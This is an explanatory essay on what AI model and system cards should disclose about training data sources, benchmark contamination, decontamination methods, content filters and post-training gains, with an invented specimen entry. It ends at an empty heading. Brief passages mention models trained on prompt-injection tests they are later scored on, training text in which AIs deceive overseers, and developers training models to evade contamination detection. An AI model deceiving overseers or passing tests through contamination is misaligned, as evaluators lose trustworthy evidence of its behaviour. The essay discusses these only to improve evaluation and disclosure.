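# What AI model reports should disclose about training data, benchmark contamination and post-training, and who enforces it

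## What a model card is and why its account of training matters

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe how the developer made it, what it is for and how it performed in tests. A system card is a longer report that covers the model as people will use it, including its safeguards and the results of safety tests. Companies use the two names loosely, and "card" alone covers both.

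Cards for the leading models have grown very long, but their accounts of training have stayed short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, has more than 300 pages but describes the training data and process in less than one page. The company wrote that it had used a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). In November, Mowshowitz reviewed the card for the successor models at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but dismissed the training section in one sentence as showing "no meaningful differences" from earlier ones.

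Four facts about training matter most to anyone trying to interpret a model's results:

- where the training data came from;
- which benchmark material the developer removed from that data or left in it (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule);
- which benchmarks the developer consulted while building the model;
- how much of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the first and usually largest stage.

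### Where cards came from

Every component in the electronics industry comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for machine learning datasets. They wanted dataset creators to answer questions about who collected the data, how and over what period, and whether the people in it had consented. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because they wanted creators to think as they wrote. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

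Model cards came from the same circle of researchers a few months later. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages. Their main concern was fairness. A face classifier can do well on average and badly on dark-skinned women, so they wanted test results broken down by group. They asked for as much detail on training data as on test data, unless the training data was proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In those cases, basic details of its make-up would be enough.

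One of the paper's two sample cards already used that exception. The card, for a classifier of toxic comments, lists its training data as "Proprietary" but also mentions comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which is more than Anthropic offered in its training section eight years later. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that outside audits should accompany the card.

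The system card began at Meta as a description of products such as Instagram's feed rather than chatbots. The feed combines many models with human reviewers and ordinary software, and a separate card for each model does not explain how the whole system ranks a post. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues therefore proposed a diagram of the whole system, with links to the model cards and a worked example that a reader could follow through it. Meta announced a prototype for Instagram's feed in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022).

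OpenAI took up the name a year later. Its *GPT-4 System Card* credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration, but mostly covered the dangers of one model and the usage policies, access controls and monitoring around it. The big developers use roughly the same form today. By the time of *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on documentation for AI systems, model cards were widely used, mainly by the companies that make the models.

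The silence about training can be traced to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. Those reasons have some force for a training recipe, which a rival could copy, but much less for a list of the benchmark questions found in the training data. OpenAI's own conduct supports this distinction, since it published a contamination analysis for GPT-4 while withholding nearly everything else.

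### How developers make a model, and where each disclosure arises

The process below is simplified, and real projects loop back through it many times.

1. **Collection.** Developers gather text, code and images. Some of it comes from crawlers, programs that copy public web pages; Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot and says that it respects the instructions site owners leave for crawlers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) the company lists public internet data, data from partners, and material that its users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The disclosure that belongs to this stage is provenance: where the data came from, who held it, when the developer collected it and on what terms.
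2. **Filtering.** Developers delete duplicates, low-quality pages, personal information and illegal material. They can use the same pass to search for benchmark questions and delete those too, which is decontamination. A card should record what they searched for, what they removed and what they knowingly left.
3. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next piece of text, over and over, across the whole collection. The result is the base model. Along the way the team saves snapshots and tests them. For GPT-4, OpenAI built a set of safety tests partly to compare snapshots during training. Once a score guides a choice in this way, the test is a development benchmark, and the duty to name it arises here and runs on until the last choice is final.
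4. **Post-training.** Developers train the base model on example answers and then, usually, with reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded behavior more likely. The share of the gains that this stage supplies is the fourth disclosure. New data comes in here as well, so the questions about provenance and benchmark material have to be asked again.
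5. **Evaluation.** The team runs the final model on its benchmarks. Ideally some are held-out benchmarks, which nobody consulted until all the choices were made.
6. **Release.** The developer publishes the model and its card. By now some of the evidence may be hard to recover, unless somebody kept records at each earlier stage.

### Benchmarks and contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Suppose a programming benchmark asks for a function that finds the longest palindrome in a string. A student posts a solution on a public website, and a crawler copies the page, which ends up in the training data. The model can now answer the question by reproducing what it has seen, so a correct answer no longer shows that it could have worked the problem out.

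*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this overlap happens. A crawler may pick up the benchmark from a public repository. The material behind the questions may be public even when the questions are not, as with reading tests that draw on Wikipedia articles. And anyone who tests a model through a company's online service sends the company the questions, which it may store and later train on.

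Their best-known example concerns GPT-4. OpenAI had reported strong results on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and said there was no contamination. An outside user then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The sample is tiny, and the newer problems could be harder, but difficulty alone does not easily explain a fall from 100% to zero. The example also shows that an assurance of no contamination is weak evidence unless the developer explains how it checked.

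### What a score of 80% could mean

Every specimen entry describes the same invented model, called the example model. It reads and writes text and code. Its developer collected data up to the end of March 2026, released the model in October 2026 and sells access to it in the European Union and California. Its headline result is 80% on a coding benchmark, solving 400 of 500 problems.

A reader with no other information would probably conclude that the model can solve about four in five problems of that difficulty. But the developer has information that could change that conclusion.

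All 500 problems in the benchmark come from twelve open-source software projects, and the training data includes the public code and discussion of all twelve. The model has therefore had a lot of practice on those projects, which may help it even with problems that were not in the training data. Its 80% score may be a fair estimate of how well it works on those projects but overstate how well it would work on a bank's private code. Searching the training data for the text of the test problems would miss this, so only a statement of where the data came from would reveal it.

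Such a search does find something else: 100 of the 500 problems are in the training data with their solutions. The model solved 96 of those 100, and 304 of the other 400. Its clean score, the score on only those items for which the search found no contamination, is therefore 304/400, or 76%. (Some of the four-point difference may have an innocent cause, since problems that people copy around the web may also be easier.)

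The developer also used this benchmark to choose among ten candidate versions of the model, and released the highest scorer. A score on 500 problems has a standard error of a little under two points. If the ten versions were equally good and their errors independent, luck alone would put the highest score about three points above the average. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the published score. A reader cannot correct for this by subtracting it from the clean score, because the contaminated problems may have affected which version was chosen.

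Last, the base model scored 45%. The other 35 points came from post-training, which was mostly reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a program could grade automatically. The benchmark is graded in much the same way, so it is unclear how well the skill carries over to work that has no automatic check, such as designing a system from a vague request. If the base model had already scored 75%, a reader would look for the explanation in the pretraining data instead.

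The 80% is still true, since the model did solve 400 problems. But the four facts affect what a reader can infer from it, and only the developer has all of them.

### Who depends on the answers

Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, perhaps have the most to lose when a model card leaves out what the model was trained on. A model trained on a safety test, or on something close to it, can pass it without being safe in other situations. OpenAI disclosed this problem in the GPT-5.4 card for two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The company wrote that both tests were "splits of the data we used for training" and so did not measure how the model would handle new attacks. Without that sentence, readers could take the scores in the table below it as evidence that the model resists new attacks.

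The same issue came up with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credited its better alignment (behaving more as its developers intend) to changes ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. To judge whether those improvements hold up in unfamiliar situations, an evaluator needs to know which tests came after the training. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it six days later to clarify which tests those were.

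Rights holders, such as authors, publishers and programmers, care most about where the training data came from. They cannot easily license their work, object to its use or sue over it if they do not know whether a developer used it. Buyers often choose between models whose scores differ by only a few points, which is about the size of the contamination effect in the example. Regulators need this information to check whether a developer has complied with the law and to judge whether the safety results it submits mean anything.

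Other researchers want to know what caused an improvement so that they can reproduce it or build on it. They have some ways to look for contamination from outside, such as giving a model the first half of a test question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods rest on assumptions about how the model was trained, and that a developer could train its model so that these methods miss the contamination.

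A short paragraph about "diverse datasets" helps neither publishers nor buyers. Publishers want to see their own names on a list of sources and have no use for an uncontaminated benchmark score, while buyers want the score and have little use for the list.

### Proposals, voluntary commitments and legal duties

People who write about model cards tend to say that developers "should" disclose something without saying what happens if they don't. The consequences depend on where the "should" comes from.

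Datasheets and model cards both began as proposals that no developer was bound to follow. So did the demand from Zhang and colleagues that developers publish contamination statistics, or the training data itself, whenever they report results on public benchmarks. A developer that ignores a proposal may look bad, but it hasn't broken a promise.

A voluntary commitment is a developer's public statement that it will do something. OpenAI, for example, described publishing its *GPT-4o System Card* as consistent with its voluntary commitments to the White House. Critics can hold a developer to its word, but the developer usually decides what counts as keeping it. A habit of disclosure is weaker still, because the developer can drop it without notice. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped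 disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, but still rated its contamination disclosure above that of OpenAI and Google.

An authority can enforce a legal duty to disclose, but only as far as the text of the law allows. The EU AI Act requires a public summary of training data on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. A California law, AB 2013, requires a separate summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, one day before the model's system card. The template's fixed heading for "model dependencies" required OpenAI to state whether it had built GPT-6 Astra by modifying an earlier model, and OpenAI answered that it had not.

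## Describing where the training data came from

Two official lists can guide the provenance part of a card. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the EU's training content summary. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) lists twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website. The EU template sorts data by kind of source, which is also a sensible order for a card. But both lists were written with rights holders and consumers in mind, and readers need more information than either requires to interpret a benchmark score.

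### The fields of a provenance entry

For each public dataset, a card should give the name, the version and the part the developer used. The version matters because maintainers add new pages and take others down after complaints. With both the name and version, a reader can download the same files and search them for her own work or for a benchmark question, which makes this the easiest field to check. The EU template requires names and links only for "large" datasets, those that make up more than 3% of the public data of the same type. A general description is enough for the rest. That threshold works for rights holders with big archives, but a file holding every question and answer from a benchmark would be a tiny fraction of 1% of the data, so the developer wouldn't have to name it.

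If the developer ran its own web crawl, the card should name the crawler, give the dates of collection and list the main domains. It should also state whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what they may copy. A site owner can look for the crawler's name in her server logs. An evaluator can use the dates to rule out contamination from a benchmark that appeared after the crawl ended. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a similar commitment in the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle robots.txt.

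The template requires developers to list the top 10% of crawled domains, ranked by how much content each supplied. (Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.) This requirement has a large gap because it covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on it can name the archive and list no domains.

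For licensed data, a useful entry lists the licensor, the kind of material and the years it covers. The template requires developers to disclose only whether they have signed commercial licenses and for which types of data. The European Commission reasoned that rights holders already know about these contracts because they are parties to them. But authors may not know that their publisher has licensed their work, and the rights holders' knowledge doesn't help someone else interpret a test result.

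If a developer trained on user data, the report should name the product the data came from, the dates the data covers, and the setting or consent that allowed the developer to use it. Customers can compare these details with the privacy policy they accepted. Evaluators can use the dates to judge whether test questions they sent to the service could be in the training data.

A report should name the model that produced any synthetic data and describe the material that model started from. If an older model had memorized a benchmark, its output could carry the questions into the new model's training data, even if the developer had removed the original web pages. A developer could also have a model paraphrase a source the developer doesn't want to name, then report the result as synthetic. The Commission's template requires the names of any generating models on the market and information about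 the others, partly to stop developers from using synthetic data to get around the rest of the form.

Finally, the card should give the size of each source after filtering, in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The template has three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That is a ten-thousandfold difference, so a developer who selects this range reveals very little about how much text was used.

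Empty fields are also a problem, because a reader cannot tell whether the developer used no user data or skipped the question. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, recommend writing "not applicable" wherever that is the answer. They also found the template's narrative answers hard to compare because developers filled them in very differently. A card can avoid that problem by using a table with fixed units.

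### What the two official lists leave out

The table sets the template's fields beside the twelve topics of AB 2013, with the topic numbers in parentheses.

| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, parent model, release date | Required | Absent |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type | Number of data points, in general ranges (3) |
| Kind of content | General description, including languages | Types of data points (4); languages absent |
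| Public datasets | Names and links above the 3% threshold, general description below it | Sources or owners (1) |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the types of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets (6), and their sources or owners (1) |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Sources or owners (1) |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, behavior, dates, content, top domains | No separate topic; sources (1) and dates (10) apply |
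| User data | Yes or no, and which products | No separate topic; personal information (7) and aggregate consumer information (8) apply |
| Synthetic data | Generating models | Whether the developer used it (12); generating models absent |
| Other data, such as scanned books or human-labeled examples | Narrative description | Sources or owners (1) |
| Intellectual property | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material (5); opt-outs absent |
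| Illegal content | General description of removal measures | No separate topic; cleaning (9) applies |
| Other cleaning and processing | Optional | Whether the developer did any, and why (9) |
| Collection dates | Latest date overall, full period for crawls | Full period, and whether collection continues (10) |
| Date of first use | Absent | Required (11) |
| How the data serves the model's purpose | Absent | Required (2) |
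| Share of each source in the mix | Absent | Absent |
| Benchmark contamination | Absent | Absent |

Neither text mentions benchmark contamination. A California developer might report a search for test questions under "cleaning", and an EU provider might mention one in an optional box, but both could comply fully without doing so. AB 2013 comes slightly closer to addressing contamination because it defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning". Read literally, that definition requires the summary to cover the benchmark datasets the developer tested the model on. But a list that mixes test data with training data does not show whether the two overlap.

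The template usefully covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, so a developer cannot satisfy it by describing only the web pages used at the start.

### Data left out on purpose

What a developer removed can affect a model as much as what it kept. Four kinds of material come up most often.

Removing illegal material is the least controversial kind of filtering. The template has a field for it and lists child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized copyrighted works as examples. Developers also remove personal data, such as phone numbers and medical details, so that the model is less likely to repeat it to strangers. Some filter out text that could help someone build a biological or other weapon.

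The fourth kind is text about AI misbehavior: fiction, research papers and transcripts in which an AI deceives the people overseeing it. A model trained on enough of this text may learn that deception is how AIs behave, or learn how researchers test for it. But removing the text may make the model less useful to people who study these problems. Safety evaluators need to know whether the developer removed it. If a model behaves well in a published test, for example, it helps to know whether descriptions of that test were removed from the training data.

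Filters for weapons content and AI misbehavior have no field of their own in either official list. The template's section on illegal content even excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. A card therefore has to add its own entry for each filter, with four items:

- the target, described precisely enough that a reader can tell what falls outside it;
- the method, such as a list of keywords, a trained classifier or human review;
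- the amount removed, with an estimate of how much of it was harmless;
- the measured effect on the knowledge or behavior the filter was meant to change, and on everything else.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows what the last item involves. It tested whether removing text about biological threats from the pretraining data would make a model hard to turn into a dangerous one. The researchers filtered the data in stages and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Those trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of biological threats and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

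They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models. Safeguards added in post-training had typically failed after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models resisted substantially better, under as many as 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, such as text retrieved by a search tool. A model card that reported only the resistance to retraining would make the filter look more protective than it is.

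The unfiltered models make this evidence convincing, but most developers will lack such models because few companies would train their largest model twice just to measure a filter. Developers can run the comparison on smaller models instead, as long as they report the models' size in the card and acknowledge there that the effect may differ at full scale.

### What complete disclosure looks like

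Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the training data of its Olmo language models along with the models. *Introducing Olmicro* announced the newest release, a set of five small base models, on November 30, 2026. Olmo 3.1, from December 2025, is a better guide for a large developer because its main model has 32 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to three downloadable datasets for Olmo 3.1's base model: a mix of 5.5 trillion tokens and two later mixes of 100 billion each. The dataset names include the size and a date code, so readers can tell which version Ai2 used.

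The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) breaks down the training data by source. One of the smaller mixes was for "midtraining", a short stage in which Ai2 trained the model further on higher-quality data. StackEdu, a collection of educational code, had 21.4 billion tokens available, of which 10 billion went into this mix, or 10% of the total. A set of synthetic reasoning about code supplied 459 million tokens, or 0.46%. Symbols in the table mark which datasets Ai2 recreated, reused or lightly filtered. A rival or someone trying to work out why the model is good at code could learn a lot from this table.

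Ai2 was just as precise about the previous generation, Olmo 2. In an account that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces, it listed the seven parts of the pretraining mix and identified the filter used to select the best tenth of one web collection. It also reported the size of the data separately from the amount of training. The two smallest models trained on the mix once, for 4 trillion tokens, while the largest trained on it one and a half times, for 6 trillion. Most model cards don't make this distinction clear, although repetition makes a model more likely to memorize its training data.

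Outside researchers have used this openness. *OLMo-Detect* is a benchmark for membership inference, which means working out from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Testing such a method requires a model whose training data is known, and Olmo 2 is one. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* described researchers who traced social reasoning back to the texts that shaped it and found that writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence.

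Ai2 is a nonprofit, though, and loses little if a competitor copies its recipe. Its example shows that complete disclosure is technically possible, but a company that sells access to its models also has to consider whether disclosure would help its competitors.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies usually object that their data is a trade secret. In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). As with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, the argument has some force for details of how a company builds its dataset, such as the exact proportions of a data mix or a clever method of generating synthetic data.

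The objection is much weaker for most of the entry. Site owners can already see a crawler's name in their logs, and a rival gains almost nothing from knowing that a company trained on its users' conversations between June and March. The Commission compromised by asking for more detail about public datasets than about private ones and not requiring the exact mix. Developers can do something similar in a card, provided they state what they have withheld and why.

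Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the silence. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that an honest disclosure can give evidence to people who want to sue over copyright or privacy. Developers may reasonably prefer the smaller risk of breaking a disclosure rule. Other people have little reason to accept the vague wording that a company's lawyers understandably want. Because entries will tend to be vaguest where the legal risk is highest, a vague entry should not reassure readers.

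### Three ways disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues also argue that data transparency policies rest on three fallacies, a criticism that applies even to developers who cooperate.

The specification gap is the difference between a rule's purpose and what it requires. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a developer trained on her drawings. AB 2013 entitles her to learn whether the datasets include copyrighted material, but for nearly any large model the answer will be yes. She needs a way to submit a drawing and learn whether it was in the training data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates this. They see the same problem with benchmarks. A description of how the developer processed the data can offer some assurance that the test questions are absent, but checking for a particular question requires access to the data, or at least the ability to query it.

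An enforcement gap exists when a rule requires disclosures but nobody makes sure they are true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American nutrition labels, which inspired many of the proposals for it. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check than food labels. A model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, and can sometimes reproduce a passage that was not in its training data, so its output alone rarely shows whether it was trained on a particular text.

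Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand them or may have no better model to switch to. Developers can also comply in useless ways, such as listing thousands of sources in no particular order. After US law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting it was less risky than omitting it. AI developers could similarly declare that every dataset "may contain" personal and copyrighted material.

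These problems are serious, but they count more against disclosure aimed at the general public than against a good model card. Shen and colleagues recommend writing for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the details for everyone else. The problems also affect some fields much less than others. A sentence about respecting all applicable laws gives researchers nothing specific to check, whereas anyone can search a named and versioned public dataset, and finding benchmark answers in it is useful.

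### Whether the EU weakened its template

Open Future, a policy group that had drafted a rival template with the Mozilla Foundation, thinks the EU conceded too much. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), published six days after the official template, credits the AI Office with adopting the group's data categories and its demand that the summary cover every stage of training. But it argues that the AI Office "watered down" the detail under pressure from industry. The official template requires broad ranges instead of exact sizes, only minimal disclosure of licensed data, and "general descriptions" of processing instead of technical ones, so a company could write that it had used state-of-the-art filters and still comply.

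Open Future's best example is the domain list. Its draft called for a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, compiled separately for text, images and video. The official version calls for a larger share, the top 10%, "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a company could read as one combined list. If text made up most of the data, the sites that supplied the images might not appear. Without weights, a reader also cannot tell a site that supplied billions of tokens from one that barely made the list.

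Open Future also objected to giving developers until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. This matters less now that developers have replaced most of those models, but the group's worry that companies would present new models as updates of old ones is still reasonable.

The criticism of the detail seems right to me only if one word is borne in mind: the Act itself calls for a "summary".

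The recital behind Article 53(1)(d), which creates the duty, describes that summary as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", so the AI Office could not easily demand some of what Open Future wanted. It could easily demand separate domain lists for text, images and video, and could add them when it next revises the template, though developers can already include them in their cards.

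### Specimen entry for the example model

The coding benchmark in this entry is the one the example model scored 80% on. All names and figures except Common Crawl are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | All pretraining and post-training data. Collection ended March 31, 2026. |
| Total size | 12 trillion tokens after filtering: 9 trillion of text and 3 trillion of code. The model went through the data once. |
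| Public datasets | 5.4 trillion tokens (45%). Common Crawl snapshots from January 2023 to December 2025 supplied 5.2 trillion. An attached file gives the name, version, link and size of the other 14 datasets. |
| Own web crawl | 4.2 trillion tokens (35%), including 2.4 trillion of code. Crawler: ExampleBot, January 2024 to March 2026. It obeys robots.txt and does not enter paywalled pages. An attached file lists the top 10% of domains, with tokens for each, separately for text and code. |
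| Known link to a reported benchmark | The crawl includes public code and discussion from all twelve projects that supply the coding benchmark's 500 problems. |
| Licensed data | 0.6 trillion tokens (5%). News archives from two named publishers, 1995 to 2025, and technical manuals from a third company, whose contract forbids naming it. |
| User data | 0.12 trillion tokens (1%). Conversations from the free chat service, June 2025 to March 2026, from users who had agreed to training. No data from business customers. |
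| Synthetic data | 1.56 trillion tokens (13%). The developer's previous model wrote coding exercises and reworded web pages from the crawl. A link leads to that model's own provenance entry. |
| Other data | 0.12 trillion tokens (1%). Worked examples by paid contractors. |
| Illegal and personal data | Matching against lists of known illegal files, then a classifier for personal details. Together they removed 1.1% of documents. The developer has not measured the effect on the model. |
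| Dangerous biology filter | Target: practical instructions for making or spreading pathogens. Method: keyword list, then a classifier. Removed: 0.4% of documents; reviewers judged 310 of a sample of 1,000 harmless. Effect: of two test models with 3 billion parameters, the filtered one scored 27% and the unfiltered one 41% on a weapons-related biology test where guessing gives 25%. Both scored 52% on general biology. The developer has not measured the effect at full scale. |
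| Documents about AI misbehavior | No filter. These documents remain in the data. |
| Withheld | The name of one licensor (contract), the prompts used to generate synthetic data (trade secret) and the biology keyword list (it could help someone find the material). |

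## Removing benchmark material before training and reporting what was removed

Developers have to search the training data to find out whether it contains benchmark questions, because a list of sources shows only where they could have entered. The best time for this decontamination is before training, while the developer can still delete what it finds. The result depends heavily on a few choices, and readers can't tell what those were if the developer writes only "we decontaminated our data" in the model card.

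### The procedure

1. List the benchmarks to search for, with the version of each. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) names 20. Safety tests belong on the list as much as coding tests do. Many benchmarks come with practice questions that anyone may train on, so the list should also state whether the search covers those or only the test questions.
2. Normalize the text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. For the open dataset in *MixtureVitae* (2025), researchers put everything in lower case, standardized the characters and dropped very common English words.
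3. Cut each benchmark item into every run of *n* consecutive words or tokens that it contains. These runs are n-grams, and the developer stores them in an index that a computer can look up quickly. The MixtureVitae team left out exam instructions and other boilerplate.
4. Scan the training data for the indexed n-grams, score the overlap and set a threshold above which a document counts as contaminated.
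5. Delete the matching passage or the whole document.
6. Log each deletion. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, researchers recorded every removed sample beside the benchmark text it matched, and published the totals for each training set and benchmark.

A second scan is an easy way to check the deletion. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) rescanned samples of a million documents after deletion and found no remaining matches. This shows that the deletion worked, but a rule that misses reworded questions the first time will miss them again.

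### Scoring one question at two thresholds

A common score is the share of a benchmark item's n-grams that also occur in a training document. For an item *q* and a document *d*,

$$\text{overlap}_n(q,d)=\frac{|G_n(q)\cap G_n(d)|}{|G_n(q)|}$$

where $G_n(x)$ is the set of different n-grams in the text *x*. A score of 1 means that every n-gram of the item occurs in the document.

Take the question "Write a function that returns the longest palindrome in a given string", and let *n* be 3 to keep the example short. The question has twelve words and therefore ten 3-grams, from "write a function" to "a given string". Two documents in the training data resemble it:

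- A beginners' exercise reads "Write a function that returns the longest word in a given string". This is a different problem, but it shares seven of the ten 3-grams and scores 70%.
- A student's post reads "Return the longest palindrome in a given string" and gives the solution. This is the same problem, but it shares only five 3-grams and scores 50%.

No threshold handles both documents correctly, because the harmless exercise scores higher than the leaked problem. The filter keeps both at a threshold of 80% and deletes both at 40%.

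Longer n-grams don't help here. Neither document shares more than seven words in a row with the question, so both score zero when *n* is 8. When *n* is 13, the question is too short to contain an n-gram, so the filter would miss an exact copy unless it had a separate rule for short items.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) applies nearly the same formula to a whole collection of text, using 50-character strings instead of words. It labels an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. "Suspicious" is a fair label for scores such as 50% or 70%, but a developer cleaning its data still has to decide whether to delete those items.

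### Choosing the rule

Developers usually pick an *n* between 8 and 13. Longer n-grams produce fewer false matches, but even 13 words in a row can match by coincidence. One of Phi-4's examples is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which could be the answer options of many exams. Microsoft listed such common 13-grams and tried not to delete text for containing them, then added a 7-gram test to catch shorter overlaps. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20. It also describes a method that starts from an 8-token match and extends it in both directions, allowing a few mismatches. This can catch a copy in which someone has changed a name or a number.

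The share of an item that must match affects the result even more. *MiST* (2026), on models for cybersecurity, reports a very sensitive rule that removed any training sample sharing a single 13-gram with the benchmark questions. This deleted about 3.78% of the samples. Most were synthetic texts built from public catalogs of software flaws and attack methods, and they matched because the questions mentioned the same catalog entries. Many of those deletions were probably unnecessary. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, the same one-match rule removed only 0.13% of a large web collection, so how much data a sensitive rule removes depends on how closely the data and the test match in subject.

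Readers also can't interpret a percentage unless the developer says what it is a percentage of. *Infini-gram* (2024) discarded a document if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams occurred in the evaluation set. This suited its test of how well a model predicts whole documents, but it would be a poor way to find test questions. A 40-word question copied into a 2,000-word web page makes up 2% of the page, so the filter would keep the page.

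Some filters look only for benchmark questions. A filter that also looks for answers can catch solutions posted without the question, but short answers such as "B" or "42" match too much unrelated text. The best compromise seems to be scoring the question and answer separately and relying mainly on the question, with the answer as supporting evidence. In reading tests, many short questions refer to one long passage, so the filter has to score the passage separately too.

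Deleting whole documents is simpler than cutting out the matching passages, and it loses little training text when matches are rare. It loses more when the document is long, such as a book that quotes one exam question.

Images need a different method. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of a picture's broad visual pattern. Resized or recompressed copies get nearly the same fingerprint as the original, but a redrawn chart or a tight crop may not. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic filtered its images this way. A later search still found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about pictures, and Anthropic left that benchmark out of its results.

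### From GPT-3 to Olmo 3

OpenAI set an early standard with GPT-3 in 2020, when it searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in benchmarks. At first it deleted every document with a match, but this removed whole books over a single phrase, so it switched to deleting only the match and the 200 characters around it. A bug left some benchmark material in the data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI instead flagged the affected test questions and scored the model without them.

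Meta also flagged test questions for Llama 3 in 2024, using runs of 8 tokens and a separate threshold for each benchmark. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites both models for filtering the benchmarks, and Phi-4 for filtering the training data. Model cards should state whether "n-gram filtering" was applied to the benchmarks or to the training data, because only filtering the training data affects what the model learns.

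Ai2 applied the 8-token search to the training data for Tülu 3, a post-training recipe it published in late 2024. It counted a training example as a match if the overlap covered more than half the tokens in a test question.

*Olmo 3* describes Ai2's current pipeline, which works in two phases to save time. A tool called decon first samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in the benchmark index. When it finds one, it then expands the match in both directions and counts how many neighboring n-grams also match. If the count passes a threshold, decon deletes the document.

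The first version of Ai2's filter failed to remove SQuAD, a reading test, because of an error in preparing the text. It also mishandled DROP, another reading test, because its questions are short and its passages long. Ai2 reported both problems and published the settings of the early and final versions. Most developers would have mentioned only the version that worked, but the failures help others see what to check in their own filters.

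The search found complete test or validation sets, often with the benchmark's text pasted into templates. Many were in Flan, a public dataset built from benchmarks. Ai2 deleted practice questions as well as test questions, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, because it also used some benchmarks' practice questions for evaluation. This is cautious, but it also removes legitimate practice material.

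*Olmo 3* states a large limit of the pipeline, which is that most of the training text was not filtered for benchmark material. Ai2 concentrated on the midtraining data and the long documents used after it, reasoning that models memorize most near the end of training. That is a reasonable use of limited effort.

The newest detailed account, *K2-Horizon* (2026), goes further. The Institute of Foundation Models adapted decon and scanned all of its training data. It lengthened the question n-grams from 5 tokens to 8, gave rare n-grams more weight than common ones, and required closer matches for short items than for long ones. It deleted entire documents that scored at least 0.85 out of 1. The institute reported 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, broken down by benchmark. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its successor MMLU-Pro account for 85% of the matches. In the worst-affected dataset,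 only 0.026% of documents matched.

### Why exact matching fails

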